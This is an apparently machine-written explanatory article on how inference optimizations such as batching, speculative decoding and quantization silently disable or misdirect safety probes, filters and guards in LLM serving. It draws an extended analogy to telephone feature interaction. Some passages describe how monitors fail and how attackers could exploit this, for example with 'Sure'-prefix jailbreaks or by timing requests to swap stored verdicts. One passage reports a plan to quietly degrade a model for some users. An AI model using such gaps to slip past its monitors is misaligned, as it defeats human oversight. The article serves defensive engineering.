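# How inference optimizations and safety interventions interfere with each other in language-model serving

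## How language models are served and where safety measures act

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public run them inside a serving engine, software that handles requests from many users at once and shares a set of expensive graphics processors (GPUs) among them. Engine developers have found many ways to make this faster and cheaper. The companies also run safety measures while the model writes, such as code that bans certain words, small detectors that read the model's internal state, or hidden statistical marks that let someone trace a text back to the model. The optimizations and safety measures act on the same computation, and an optimization and a safety measure that each work well alone can fail when used together, often without an error message. Telephone engineers call this problem feature interaction,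 a term they used when services such as call waiting and call forwarding began to interfere with each other.

Outsiders can closely study the interference between optimizations and safety measures only in engines whose code is public, such as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, and according to PyTorch's *vLLM* page, its developers designed it for large-scale production traffic.

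### One request, from prompt to text

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the vLLM engine's code as of August 2025. The engine splits the prompt into tokens, gives the request an identifier and puts it in a queue. When the request's turn comes, the model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill. Unless the prompt is very long, this takes a single forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. It also computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, two vectors that later tokens need to take account of it. The engine stores the keys and values in GPU memory as the KV cache, in blocks of 16 tokens by default.

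The model uses the activations at the last position to compute the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The engine turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the first token of the answer at random, a step called sampling. Sampling depends on settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities.

In the decode phase that follows, each step runs a forward pass over only the newest token and then samples the next one. The cache already holds what the model needs from earlier tokens. The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-text token, reaches a length limit or generates a stop string set by the operator. In streaming mode, the engine sends tokens to the user as they are generated, which is why chatbot answers appear gradually.

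The GPU's arithmetic speed limits prefill. During decode, the GPU spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, because it needs all of them to compute each token.

### Five ways to make it faster

Continuous batching runs many requests through one forward pass, so the engine fetches the weights from memory once for the whole batch. Requests can join or leave the batch at every step. vLLM concatenates their tokens into one long sequence and uses masks so that each token attends only to tokens from its own request.

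Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A small draft model, or a simpler method that looks for repeated phrases, proposes several tokens, and the large "target" model checks them together in one pass. A pass that checks *k* proposed tokens can yield up to *k* + 1 tokens. The standard rule for accepting and rejecting proposed tokens keeps the output probabilities the same as if the target model had generated the text alone.

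Prefix caching reduces prefill computation when a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The engine reuses the stored KV blocks for those tokens and processes only the remaining prompt tokens. This happens, for example, when an operator puts the same long instructions at the start of every conversation.

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model takes up less memory and the GPU fetches it faster, but rounding introduces errors.

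CUDA graphs avoid the overhead of launching GPU operations one by one from Python, which most engine code is written in. At start-up, vLLM runs the model on dummy inputs and records the sequence of GPU operations. It then replays the recording without running the Python code that produced it. The alternative is eager mode, in which Python launches each operation every time the model runs.

These optimizations are standard. vLLM's feature list includes continuous batching, CUDA graphs, quantization and speculative decoding, and prefix caching and CUDA graphs are on by default. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) attached a safety check to a small model in vLLM through an ordinary Python hook. The hook forced eager mode, which disables CUDA graphs, and the engine kept only 35 to 49% of its normal throughput. Few operators will accept that slowdown on every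 request, so safety measures have to work alongside the optimizations.

### Where safety measures sit on the same path

Trained refusal, a model's learned habit of declining harmful requests, is stored in the weights, so it carries over to any serving engine without extra code. It is also rather shallow. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) cites findings from several research groups that models refuse mainly through their first few output tokens, such as "I cannot". If an attacker makes the answer begin with "Sure", the model will probably comply. Such weaknesses led Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind to turn to additional monitoring in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

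The other measures are decode-time interventions: they read or change the model's computation or output while it generates text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. In the simplest kind, the probe multiplies the activation vector $x_j$ at each of $n$ tokens by a learned vector $w$, averages the results, adds a constant $b$ and raises a flag if

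$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big) > \tau,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is a threshold that developers choose on a validation set, examples they keep apart from both the training data and the final test data. The attraction is the price, because the model has computed the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work this out for a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. It needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier of 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

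Kramár and colleagues' probes score the prompt, so they depend on prefill. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic also scores the answer during decode, and it keeps a running average of its scores so that one odd token does not trigger it. The engine therefore has to carry this average from step to step for every request, which it could lose or mix up with another request's.

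Steering acts at the same point as a probe, but it changes the activations instead of only reading them. It adds a vector to push the model towards refusing, for example, or away from some unwanted behaviour. Later layers build on the changed activations, so steering can also alter the input to a probe there.

Next, a logits processor changes the logits before a token is sampled. Its simplest use is to ban a token by setting that token's logit to minus infinity, which reduces its probability to zero. vLLM uses the same method to force answers into a given format. It tracks the answer's position in a grammar, blocks every token that the grammar does not allow there, and updates the position after each token is sampled. Banning a phrase of several tokens requires similar tracking, because the last token is forbidden only when it follows the others.

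Safer-decoding schemes also change how tokens are chosen. SafeDecoding, as Wang and colleagues describe it, uses a second copy of the model, fine-tuned for caution. It considers only tokens that rank high in both models and scores each one as $P(x) + \alpha\,(P'(x) - P(x))$, where $P$ is the original model's probability, $P'$ is the cautious model's, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the cautious model shifts the score. It applies this scoring only to the first few tokens of the answer, where refusals begin. Wang and colleagues' own method replaces the second copy with a much smaller safety-trained model, which also speeds up generation by serving as the draft model in speculative decoding. When the two models often disagree about the next token, the method treats the request as suspicious and gives the small model more weight.

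A watermark makes the random draw of each token depend on a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can later test whether a text contains more of the tokens the key favours than chance would produce, but an ordinary reader sees nothing unusual. Some schemes adjust the logits just before the draw instead.

Output guards act last. They are separate classifiers that check the text at or before release. Anthropic describes its own as Claude models prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations of its policies in real time. A guard is independent of the model's internals and easy to update, but it can't detect a violation until the model has generated some text.

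### Who runs these measures in production

Google uses probes to detect misuse in public-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped that deployment. They recommend a cascade in which the probe handles clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a language model. In their tests on hacking requests, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

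Anthropic adopted a similar design to reduce computing costs. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, were separate models that checked the input and the output. They added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. In the successor that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without blocking any of it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

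By June 2026, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with a probe of this kind. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the probe screens all traffic for hacking requests. If it flags a request and a second classifier confirms the result, a weaker model usually takes over, and the user sees a notice.

Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the first version of Fable 5's system card, in which Anthropic listed steering vectors among the methods it would use to quietly make the model less useful to people building rival models. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison also reported that researchers protested, and that within two days Anthropic announced it would replace the hidden measures with the visible switch to a weaker model.

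Developers will probably rely more on probes. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models solve more problems without putting their reasoning into words, which makes it more urgent to deploy monitors that read activations directly. Zhang and colleagues point out that none of the accounts of production probes explains how the serving system keeps each score attached to the right request, or how it holds back text until the score is in. Google and Anthropic may well have solved both problems, but outsiders cannot tell.

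### Four ways an optimization can spoil a measure

A decode-time intervention protects people only if it runs in time, on the right request, at the right token position, and on the numerical values its developers tuned it for. Optimizations can break each of these conditions.

Inference optimizations can prevent a safety measure from running. A probe attached to the model's Python code gets no input when the engine replays a CUDA graph, because the replay doesn't execute that code. Prefix caching can also deprive a probe that reads the whole prompt of part of its input. The engine skips the forward pass over the cached tokens and keeps only their keys and values, which are not the probe's usual input.

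A safety measure can run but act on the wrong request or token position. In a shared batch, a request's activations are a few rows among many, and the rows move as other requests finish. Code that identifies requests by row number can score one user's text and refuse another user's request. Speculative decoding can break measures that assume each step adds exactly one token. A step may carry five draft tokens of which the target model keeps two, so a counter or running average already updated for all five is then wrong.

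Optimizations can also change the numbers a safety measure works with. Quantization shifts the activations that a probe reads. Batching also shifts them, but by far less. When other requests share the pass, the GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result slightly because each addition is rounded. Zhang and colleagues expect a tiny shift to change only decisions very close to the threshold, whereas coarse quantization could in principle move many scores at once. Trained refusal has no code for an engine to skip, but quantization can still affect it by rounding the weights it depends on.

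A safety check can finish after the engine has released the text, and a streaming service cannot take back what a user has already read. Anything that lets the engine run ahead of its checks increases the amount of text released before it is checked. For example, speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one step, and some engines start the next step before they finish the bookkeeping for the last one. An operator can prevent this by holding the whole answer until every check is done, but then the user waits longer to see any text.

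### Why the failures are silent

In most of these cases the engine reports no error, because it still processes requests and returns tokens. The model does not need a probe to generate text, so its output is just as fluent without one.

A safety system's failure is harder to spot because real alarms are rare. At the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a working system would intervene in about one of every 2,000 exchanges, and the other 1,999 would look the same if it failed.

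Engineers test a new optimization, usually by checking that the model still scores as well as before on standard mathematics or programming problems. Such problems do not trigger safety measures. When Zhang and colleagues ran a probe-based policy on 3,042 ordinary requests, it intervened on 2.2% of them, but on none from the two standard test sets included, GSM8K for arithmetic and HumanEval+ for code, so switching the probe off would not have changed the scores on either set.

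Even a tester who types in a harmful request may not notice that a safety measure is missing, because the model's trained refusal can still block the request. In the same study, the unprotected model, Qwen3-4B, produced harmful answers to 39.4% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the probe policy cut that to 3.3%. If the probe stopped working, a single HarmBench prompt would still fail to get a harmful answer about 60% of the time. To detect the difference, the tester has to run a large batch of such prompts on the engine exactly as the operator has configured it for customers.

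## The feature-interaction problem in telephone networks

When computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, telephone companies could sell extra services, or features, on top of ordinary calls. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, explains that engineers have organized telephone software around features ever since. The basic service connects two people. Features such as call waiting, call forwarding and voice mail are optional additions, and subscribers can turn many of them on and off themselves. Features are easy to add, but they often interfere with one another because they all modify the same basic service.

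The phrase "feature interaction" seems to date from 1983, when Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies, published a large set of feature descriptions, according to *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem* (Areces, Bouma and de Rijke, 1999). Zave's web page *About Feature Interaction* dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s, while Bredereke's *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (2002) dates it to the end of that decade. Bredereke writes that by 2002 switching systems had hundreds of features and were among the largest software systems in the world, and that interactions had become a serious obstacle to adding more features.

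Even a few features could produce many interactions. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features at Bellcore, including call waiting, three-way calling and the 911 emergency number. The industry's specifications listed interactions for 20 of the 28 possible pairs, and 37 interactions in all.

In 1992 researchers from universities and telephone companies met in St. Petersburg, Florida, for the first Feature Interaction Workshop. The series reached its tenth meeting in 2009, and most of the research on the subject appeared in its proceedings.

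### What counts as an interaction

Au and Atlee, in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, say that two features interact if one of them behaves differently depending on whether the other is present. This broad definition includes helpful interactions, such as when Bob's personal directory makes caller identification display "Alice" instead of her number.

Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, describe a stricter test. Call the basic telephone service $S$ and the two features $F_1$ and $F_2$. Engineers write down a property $\varphi_1$ that the first feature should guarantee and a property $\varphi_2$ for the second. Each feature works alone:

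$$S + F_1 \models \varphi_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S + F_2 \models \varphi_2,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The features interact if the system with both of them violates at least one property:

$$S + F_1 + F_2 \not\models \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2.$$

The test can't detect the violation of a property that the engineers didn't write down. It also flags some combinations that the designers wanted, so somebody still has to decide which interactions are bad. Zave gives the example of a phone with several features for handling a busy line, each with its own priority. Only the feature with the highest priority acts, so the others violate their stand-alone descriptions, as the designers intended.

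A new feature also changes the service underneath it. Areces and colleagues show this with a feature that lets subscribers refuse calls from numbers on a blacklist. Their formal description of the basic service includes a rule that an idle phone rings when somebody dials it. Adding a rule that calls from blacklisted numbers never ring makes the description contradict itself, even with no other feature present. They have to limit the old rule to callers who are not on the list, and add that blacklisted callers hear a busy tone. Logicians call such a system non-monotonic, because a new statement can make an old conclusion false. A feature designed around the old rule may therefore stop working.

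### Two examples

If Bob subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, both features respond when Carol calls him while he is talking to Alice.

1. On a basic line, Carol would hear a busy tone.
2. Call waiting should play a tone in Bob's ear and let him switch to Carol. This is $\varphi_1$.
3. Call forwarding on busy should send Carol's call to another number that Bob has chosen. This is $\varphi_2$.
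4. If the switch forwards the call, Bob hears no tone and $\varphi_1$ fails. If it plays the tone and keeps the call on Bob's line, $\varphi_2$ fails.

An engineer can see this conflict by comparing the two descriptions, since both begin with "the line is busy and a call arrives". Fixing it is harder because neither outcome is correct for every subscriber. The network can give one feature priority, but as Areces and colleagues note, this effectively disables the other.

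The second example is harder to spot and involves a protective feature, originating call screening, which stops a phone from reaching certain numbers. Alice's phone has this feature, with Carol's number on the forbidden list. Bob's phone forwards calls to Carol when it is busy.

1. Alice dials Bob.
2. The screening software looks for Bob's number on the list, doesn't find it and lets the call proceed.
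3. Bob's line is busy, so his forwarding feature sends the call to Carol.
4. Carol answers, and Alice is connected to a number that her phone should never reach.

Forwarding has worked and $\varphi_2$ holds, but $\varphi_1$, the guarantee that Alice's phone cannot reach Carol, does not. The network reports no fault because it has set up an ordinary call. Calder and colleagues point out that the two features may also run on different switches, so neither switch necessarily has complete information.

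People could exploit this. In Bredereke's version, parents use screening to restrict their child's calls. The child sets the home phone to forward to a forbidden number and then dials the home number. If the software checks the screening list before it applies the forwarding, the call goes through.

Bredereke shows that applying forwarding first and then checking the final destination also fails. In his example, a subscriber who has blocked all long-distance calls goes to stay with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards incoming calls there. The screening software treats each forwarded call as a forbidden long-distance call and blocks it. Always giving the protective feature priority can therefore block calls the subscriber wants.

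Bredereke traces the problem to an unwritten assumption by the designers of call screening that a call reaches the number the caller dialed. Call forwarding made that assumption false without any change to the screening code. He proposes redefining "called user" to account for forwarding, then rebuilding every feature that relies on the concept.

### Causes and remedies

Keck and Kuehn (1998) surveyed ten years of research in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*. They wrote that interactions have many sources, including conflicting requirements and contention for resources. Call waiting and forwarding on busy, for example, have conflicting requirements. Contention for resources was common on telephones because they had few buttons and tones. Griffeth describes the "flash", a brief press on the hook switch, which could mean "give me a dial tone", "add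 this person to the call", "switch to the other caller" or "drop the last person added", depending on which feature was active. The network usually avoided the ambiguity by turning one feature off.

Bredereke had a similar problem with a calling card. Pressing "#" ended one call and started another on the same card, but voice-mail systems also used "#" to let mailbox owners identify themselves. The card company solved this by making callers hold the button down for at least two seconds.

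An earlier Bellcore paper, *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993), sorted a collection of examples by a different set of causes. Bredereke gives the main groups as violated assumptions, limited network support and problems intrinsic to distributed systems. The last group includes problems caused by unlucky timing. Zave describes a feature that waits until two phones are free and then connects them. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, the two attempts can start at the same time, block each other and retry after the same delay. They may keep failing even though both phones are idle between attempts.

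Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, grouped the remedies into three classes:

- **Avoidance** prevents unwanted interactions from arising.
- **Detection** assumes that interactions exist and looks for ways to find them.
- **Resolution** assumes that engineers or the network have found an interaction, and limits the harm it does.

Areces and colleagues add a second distinction, between work engineers do off-line, before they release a feature, and on-line, while calls are running. Cameron and Velthuijsen judged that every existing approach solved only part of the problem. Keck and Kuehn largely agreed five years later, explaining that no single approach could cope because the causes were so varied.

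### What the research achieved

Calder and colleagues identified three main lines of research. Software-engineering approaches build checks for interactions into the way companies specify and develop features. Formal methods describe features in a mathematical language and use software to search for contradictions. On-line techniques detect and settle conflicts during a call. Formal methods had about four times as many papers as on-line techniques, and software engineering had about twice as many.

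Calder and colleagues give a mixed assessment of the results. Most of the experiments were small, and researchers tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, although the goal was to find new ones. Few working networks used on-line techniques. However, two detection contests turned up unexpected interactions, and formal work made it much clearer why the problem is hard, particularly because features alter the service they extend. Formal work also forced engineers to state assumptions they had left vague. Telephone companies kept quiet about their methods, so Calder and colleagues had little evidence of practical success and could only assume that the industry had adopted some of the research.

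They expected the problem to grow because deregulation was opening networks to competing suppliers who would not share their designs, so more services would first run together on a live network. They therefore predicted that on-line techniques would become more important, perhaps guided by off-line analysis. They also expected internet telephony to remove whole classes of interactions by giving services more ways to signal to each other. Zave was less hopeful, listing eight common causes of interactions and expecting internet telephony to ease only one, the use of a single signal for several purposes.

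Later manuals suggest that companies kept managing interactions case by case. Cisco's *Feature Interactions* (2007), a chapter in the manual for one of its telephone switches, covers which features take precedence and how one feature can inhibit another. The telephone vendor Clearspan (2020) published a guide to interactions arranged by service, with separate chapters for call waiting and for two ways of cancelling it. The theory also remains unsettled. The full title of *WIFI* (March 2026), a research talk by Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, is a question about what a feature interaction is.

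### How far the comparison with model serving goes

Bredereke uses "feature" for almost any change to a system, even an increase in the number of lines a switch can handle. An inference optimization is a feature in this sense, even though customers don't choose it and shouldn't notice it. Continuous batching is fairly close to the increase in lines. The property an optimization is meant to satisfy is usually that the model gives the same answers faster or more cheaply, which does not cover safety code that somebody else has attached to the model's internals.

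Optimizations and safety measures in language-model serving can respond to the same event, as call waiting and call forwarding do in a telephone network. For example, logits processors, watermarks and speculative decoding all act on the choice of the next token.

Optimizations in model serving can also break hidden assumptions, as new features did in telephone networks. Call forwarding changed the meaning of "the called user". Speculative decoding similarly changes the meaning of "a step" for code that expects one new token each time. Zave describes a forwarding feature that replaces the original caller's number with the forwarder's. A blocked caller can then get through because the blocking software checks the wrong number. Code that identifies requests by their row in a batch can fail in the same way.

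The work is also divided among people who may never meet. The developers of an open-source engine can't test it with a probe that a laboratory keeps private. Five common optimizations and seven kinds of safety measure already form 35 pairs to test, not counting combinations of three.

The comparison is weaker where it relies on precise specifications. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts tax software with a system that captions photographs. A tax return is right or wrong, so engineers can check each component and find the one at fault. The caption system combines three learned models, and people can disagree about whether its output is good. Better components also don't guarantee a better result. In one case, the system described a teddy bear sitting on a computer, although the photograph showed no computer. When researchers corrected the list of detected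 objects by hand, the new caption included a person who wasn't there.

Similarly, if developers chose a probe's threshold using a quantized model, running the model at full precision could make the probe less accurate, even though the model's own calculations had improved.

A learned safety measure also fails the strict telephone test before anyone adds an optimization. Suppose that $\varphi_1$ is "no harmful answer reaches a user". Zhang and colleagues' probe policy still let through a few harmful answers on HarmBench, so $\varphi_1$ was false from the start. A usable version has to compare rates. Let $r$ be the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer, $F_1$ the probe and $F_2$ the optimization. The two interact badly if

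$$r(S + F_1 + F_2) > r(S + F_1) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase the operator will accept. The operator has to choose this number, and the result depends on the prompts in the test. Small losses can also add up. If $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point and each of three optimizations costs half a point, each one passes alone, but together they could raise the rate by one and a half points. Kästner and colleagues say of accuracy measures in general: "This does not compose nicely."

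Kästner and colleagues note that engineers can still state some exact requirements for systems with learned parts. In model serving, an operator can require that the probe scores every token, that each score stays with the right request, and that no text leaves before its score arrives. One counterexample shows that an engine violates such a rule, just as one forwarded call shows that screening has failed. The telephone test therefore works almost unchanged when an optimization skips, misdirects or delays a safety measure. When an optimization only shifts the numbers that the measure uses, engineers have to compare error rates.

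## How batching mixes up requests and shifts the numbers

Continuous batching can attach a safety measure's score or decision to the wrong request. It can also change the score slightly, because the rounding in GPU arithmetic depends on how many requests share the batch. Careful programming prevents the mix-ups, but the rounding differences remain unless the operator accepts slower arithmetic.

### State stored by row

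During decode, the engine arranges the batch as a table with one row of numbers per request. Suppose an operator adds a probe that scores each answer while the model writes it. The probe's code saves a verdict, "allow" or "refuse", under the row number and looks it up when the answer is complete. Ana has asked for a recipe, Ben for a translation and Cleo for instructions on how to break into a computer. The probe has already saved "refuse" under Cleo's row number.

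| | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved verdict | allow | allow | refuse |
| Requests at the start | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| After Ana's answer ends | Cleo | Ben | (empty) |
| After Dan joins | Cleo | Ben | Dan |

When Ana's answer ends, the engine closes the gap by moving the last request, Cleo's, to row 0. Row 0 still holds Ana's saved verdict, "allow", so the code releases Cleo's answer unless the rest of it triggers the probe again. Dan then joins with a homework question and gets row 2, where Cleo's "refuse" remains, so the code refuses his harmless request.

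None of this produces an error message, and a developer who tests one request at a time won't notice it, because a lone request never changes rows. Safe code has to move a request's saved state whenever the request changes rows, and give every new request an empty state.

### How vLLM reports changes to the batch

vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, a guide for developers who write their own, explains how the engine helps them keep track. Before a forward pass, vLLM gives each logits processor a list of the requests it has removed from the batch, added to it or moved within it. If nothing has changed, there is no list. In the example, the first list would say that the engine removed the request in row 0 and moved the one in row 2 to row 0. The next would say that it added a request at row 2. A processor that followed both lists would delete Ana's verdict, carry Cleo's to row 0 and start afresh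 for Dan.

A processor must handle removals first, then additions, then moves. Suppose a request joins at row 5 and the engine then swaps rows 5 and 3 to make the attention computation more efficient. The list still gives the addition as row 5, so code that handles the swap first will save the new request's settings under row 5, although the request is now in row 3.

New requests can also replace finished ones directly. vLLM then lists only the addition, without a removal, and its developers note in the source code that an added or moved request may replace an existing one in the same row. Code that clears its state only after a removal will miss these cases. The guide's example processor, which restricts a request to a single permitted token, handles them by deleting any setting left in the row when a new request does not use the restriction. Without this deletion, the new request could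 be subject to the previous user's restriction.

Developers can avoid tracking the rows themselves by writing code for a single request and putting it in a wrapper that vLLM supplies. The wrapper processes the rows one after another, which can be too slow for a busy service.

The newer version of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* describes an interface without the lists. Each request gets a numbered slot for its saved state, and at every step vLLM supplies a map from rows to slots. The guide warns developers that "a logits row is not a request". The change resembles Bredereke's redefinition of "called user" for telephone features. Processors that use the map are no longer affected when requests move between rows, but they must still reset saved state. vLLM reuses slots and does not notify the processor when a request leaves, so the processor must overwrite everything in the slot when a new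 request arrives. The engine rejects processors written for the old interface with a clear error at start-up, so an operator who upgrades will discover the incompatibility before serving any users.

### What row keying did in a test

To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues submitted 852 prompts twice each (1,704 requests) and capped the answers at 512 tokens so that requests kept joining and leaving the batch. Their own system saves all state under the request's identifier and creates an empty record when a request arrives. Across 37,488 requests with three kinds of detector, it never assigned a score or decision to the wrong request.

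The researchers then saved the state by row and removed the reset, but left the probes and thresholds unchanged. Under a policy that checks the answer after every token, 904 of the 1,704 decisions (53%) changed. In 878 of those, the original policy had refused a HarmBench request and the altered version released the answer. Rounding cannot explain this, because they ran the test in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, in which the numbers computed for a request do not depend on the rest of the batch.

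A second policy, which checks each answer once after 64 tokens, failed more safely. It verifies that every expected measurement has arrived for each request. The mix-ups left some measurements missing, so the policy refused the affected requests. Some users would have been refused wrongly, but no unchecked answer would have gone out, and the operator would have had a record of the failures.

The test was deliberately harsh, with many harmful prompts and constant turnover. A service with mostly ordinary traffic would release far fewer harmful answers because it would receive fewer harmful prompts. However, an attacker can recreate some of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who sends many requests at once and varies their lengths, which influences when rows become free.

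### Why the same sum can have two answers

A score can change with the batch even when it is matched to the right request. *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, separates two requirements: the engine must supply the right tokens, positions and cache for each request, and the GPU must do the arithmetic in the same order every time.

The order matters because computers keep a limited number of digits. Imagine a machine that rounds to three significant digits after every addition and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and the same happens with the other two small numbers. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs, the last two first make 0.8, which is large enough to count:

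$$((100+0.4)+0.4)+0.4 \;\to\; 100, \qquad (100+0.4)+(0.4+0.4) \;\to\; 101.$$

The exact answer is 101.2. The machine is not much coarser than real hardware. Many operators serve models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum of four numbers to show how batch size determines the order of addition. A kernel, the GPU program for one operation, divides its work among many small processors. If there are two processors and only one request in the batch, the kernel splits that request's four numbers into pairs so that neither processor is idle. With four requests, there is enough work without splitting, so each processor adds all four of a request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request gets 101 when it runs alone and 100 when it shares the batch.

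Matrix multiplication and attention involve much longer sums of this kind. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real code in which the batch size determines how many pieces the kernel splits a sum into and which memory pages each piece covers. The engine may also switch to a different kernel when the batch grows. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on the SGLang engine changed its answers to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

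*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) attributes the rounding differences to how the GPU groups a request's own numbers. The content of the other requests does not affect these differences, so one user's harmful prompt cannot leak into another user's probe score through rounding.

The differences are also repeatable. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each text alone twice and never saw a token change. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the kernel library used the same method of addition for all three. One small model showed no differences at any tested batch size when the input was 512 tokens long, but at 384 tokens, more than half of the steps showed a difference in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who used only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that the deployment had no such problem.

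### When a shift changes a token or a verdict

Most of these shifts have no visible effect. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest logit. Call the two highest logits $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and suppose that batching changes each by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the leader falls by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up rises by $\varepsilon$, so the choice can change only if

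$$\ell_1 - \ell_2 \le 2\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.15 is at risk and a lead of 0.5 is safe. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found this pattern in a model with half a billion parameters. Of 32,640 steps, 62 produced a different token in a batch of 32, and in all 62 the lead was below 0.05.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured larger models. They compared batched requests with a batch-invariant reference and counted tokens only up to the first difference, because after that the two answers build on different text. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, between about 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped. The replacement was nearly always one of the model's other leading candidates, and for the four standard Llama and Qwen models it was always among the top three.

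Low rates per token add up over a long answer. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.48% on one of the mathematics sets. If that rate were constant, the first ten tokens of an answer would have about a 95% chance of staying unchanged, but the first 200 would have only a 38% chance. Refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens, so they are probably less likely to change than the details of a long answer.

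A similar condition applies to a probe. For the simple averaging probe with learned vector $w$, let $s$ be the score before the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1, and $t$ the threshold on the same scale. If batching shifts the activation vector at each of the $n$ tokens by $\Delta x_j$, the verdict on the same text can change only if

$$|s - t| \;\le\; \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}\Delta x_j\Big|.$$

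In Zhang and colleagues' test with duplicate prompts, the two copies received different probe verdicts in 0.8 to 6.3% of pairs with normal kernels. In batch-invariant mode, the two copies received the same verdict in all 5,964 pairs. Some of the disagreements may not be due to borderline scores. When batching changes a token early in an answer, the two answers diverge and the probe scores different texts, perhaps only one of which deserves a refusal.

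Most chat services draw tokens at random at a temperature above zero, so batching changes the odds of each token instead of reversing a choice. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured these odds for four models on Nvidia and Huawei hardware in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). Batching noticeably changed probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but had much less effect on those near 0 or 1. A model that is almost certain to refuse will therefore remain almost certain to do so. An attacker with a borderline prompt can already resubmit it and hope for a different result, so rounding differences from batching probably add little risk.

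### Whether batching changes refusals

These token-flip rates come from ordinary tasks such as mathematics. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) examined refusals in four linked studies, all at temperature zero, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

In the initial study, Kadadekar ran the same prompts through three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to reveal bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. An automatic scorer labelled each answer, and any change of label between batch conditions counted as a flip. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affected safety more than other abilities.

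Much of that difference disappeared when a reviewer read the answers. Only 17 of the 63 candidate flips were real, and the other 46 were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change of behaviour. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, close to the capability figure. But the capability figure still comes from the automatic scorer, and the correction relies on one person's judgement.

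A larger study of 15 models, with 127,224 records, found no general tendency for batching to affect safety more than capability. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Labels flipped from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times, so on balance batching made these models slightly more cautious. The rate of safety flips ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the kind of safety training did not explain the variation.

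The best predictor of safety flips was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is expected, since a label can hardly flip if the text stays the same, but text changes are still a warning sign that is easy to check because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The flip rates may be too high, because Kadadekar scored this study automatically, and 73% of the candidates that the reviewer had checked in the initial study were false alarms.

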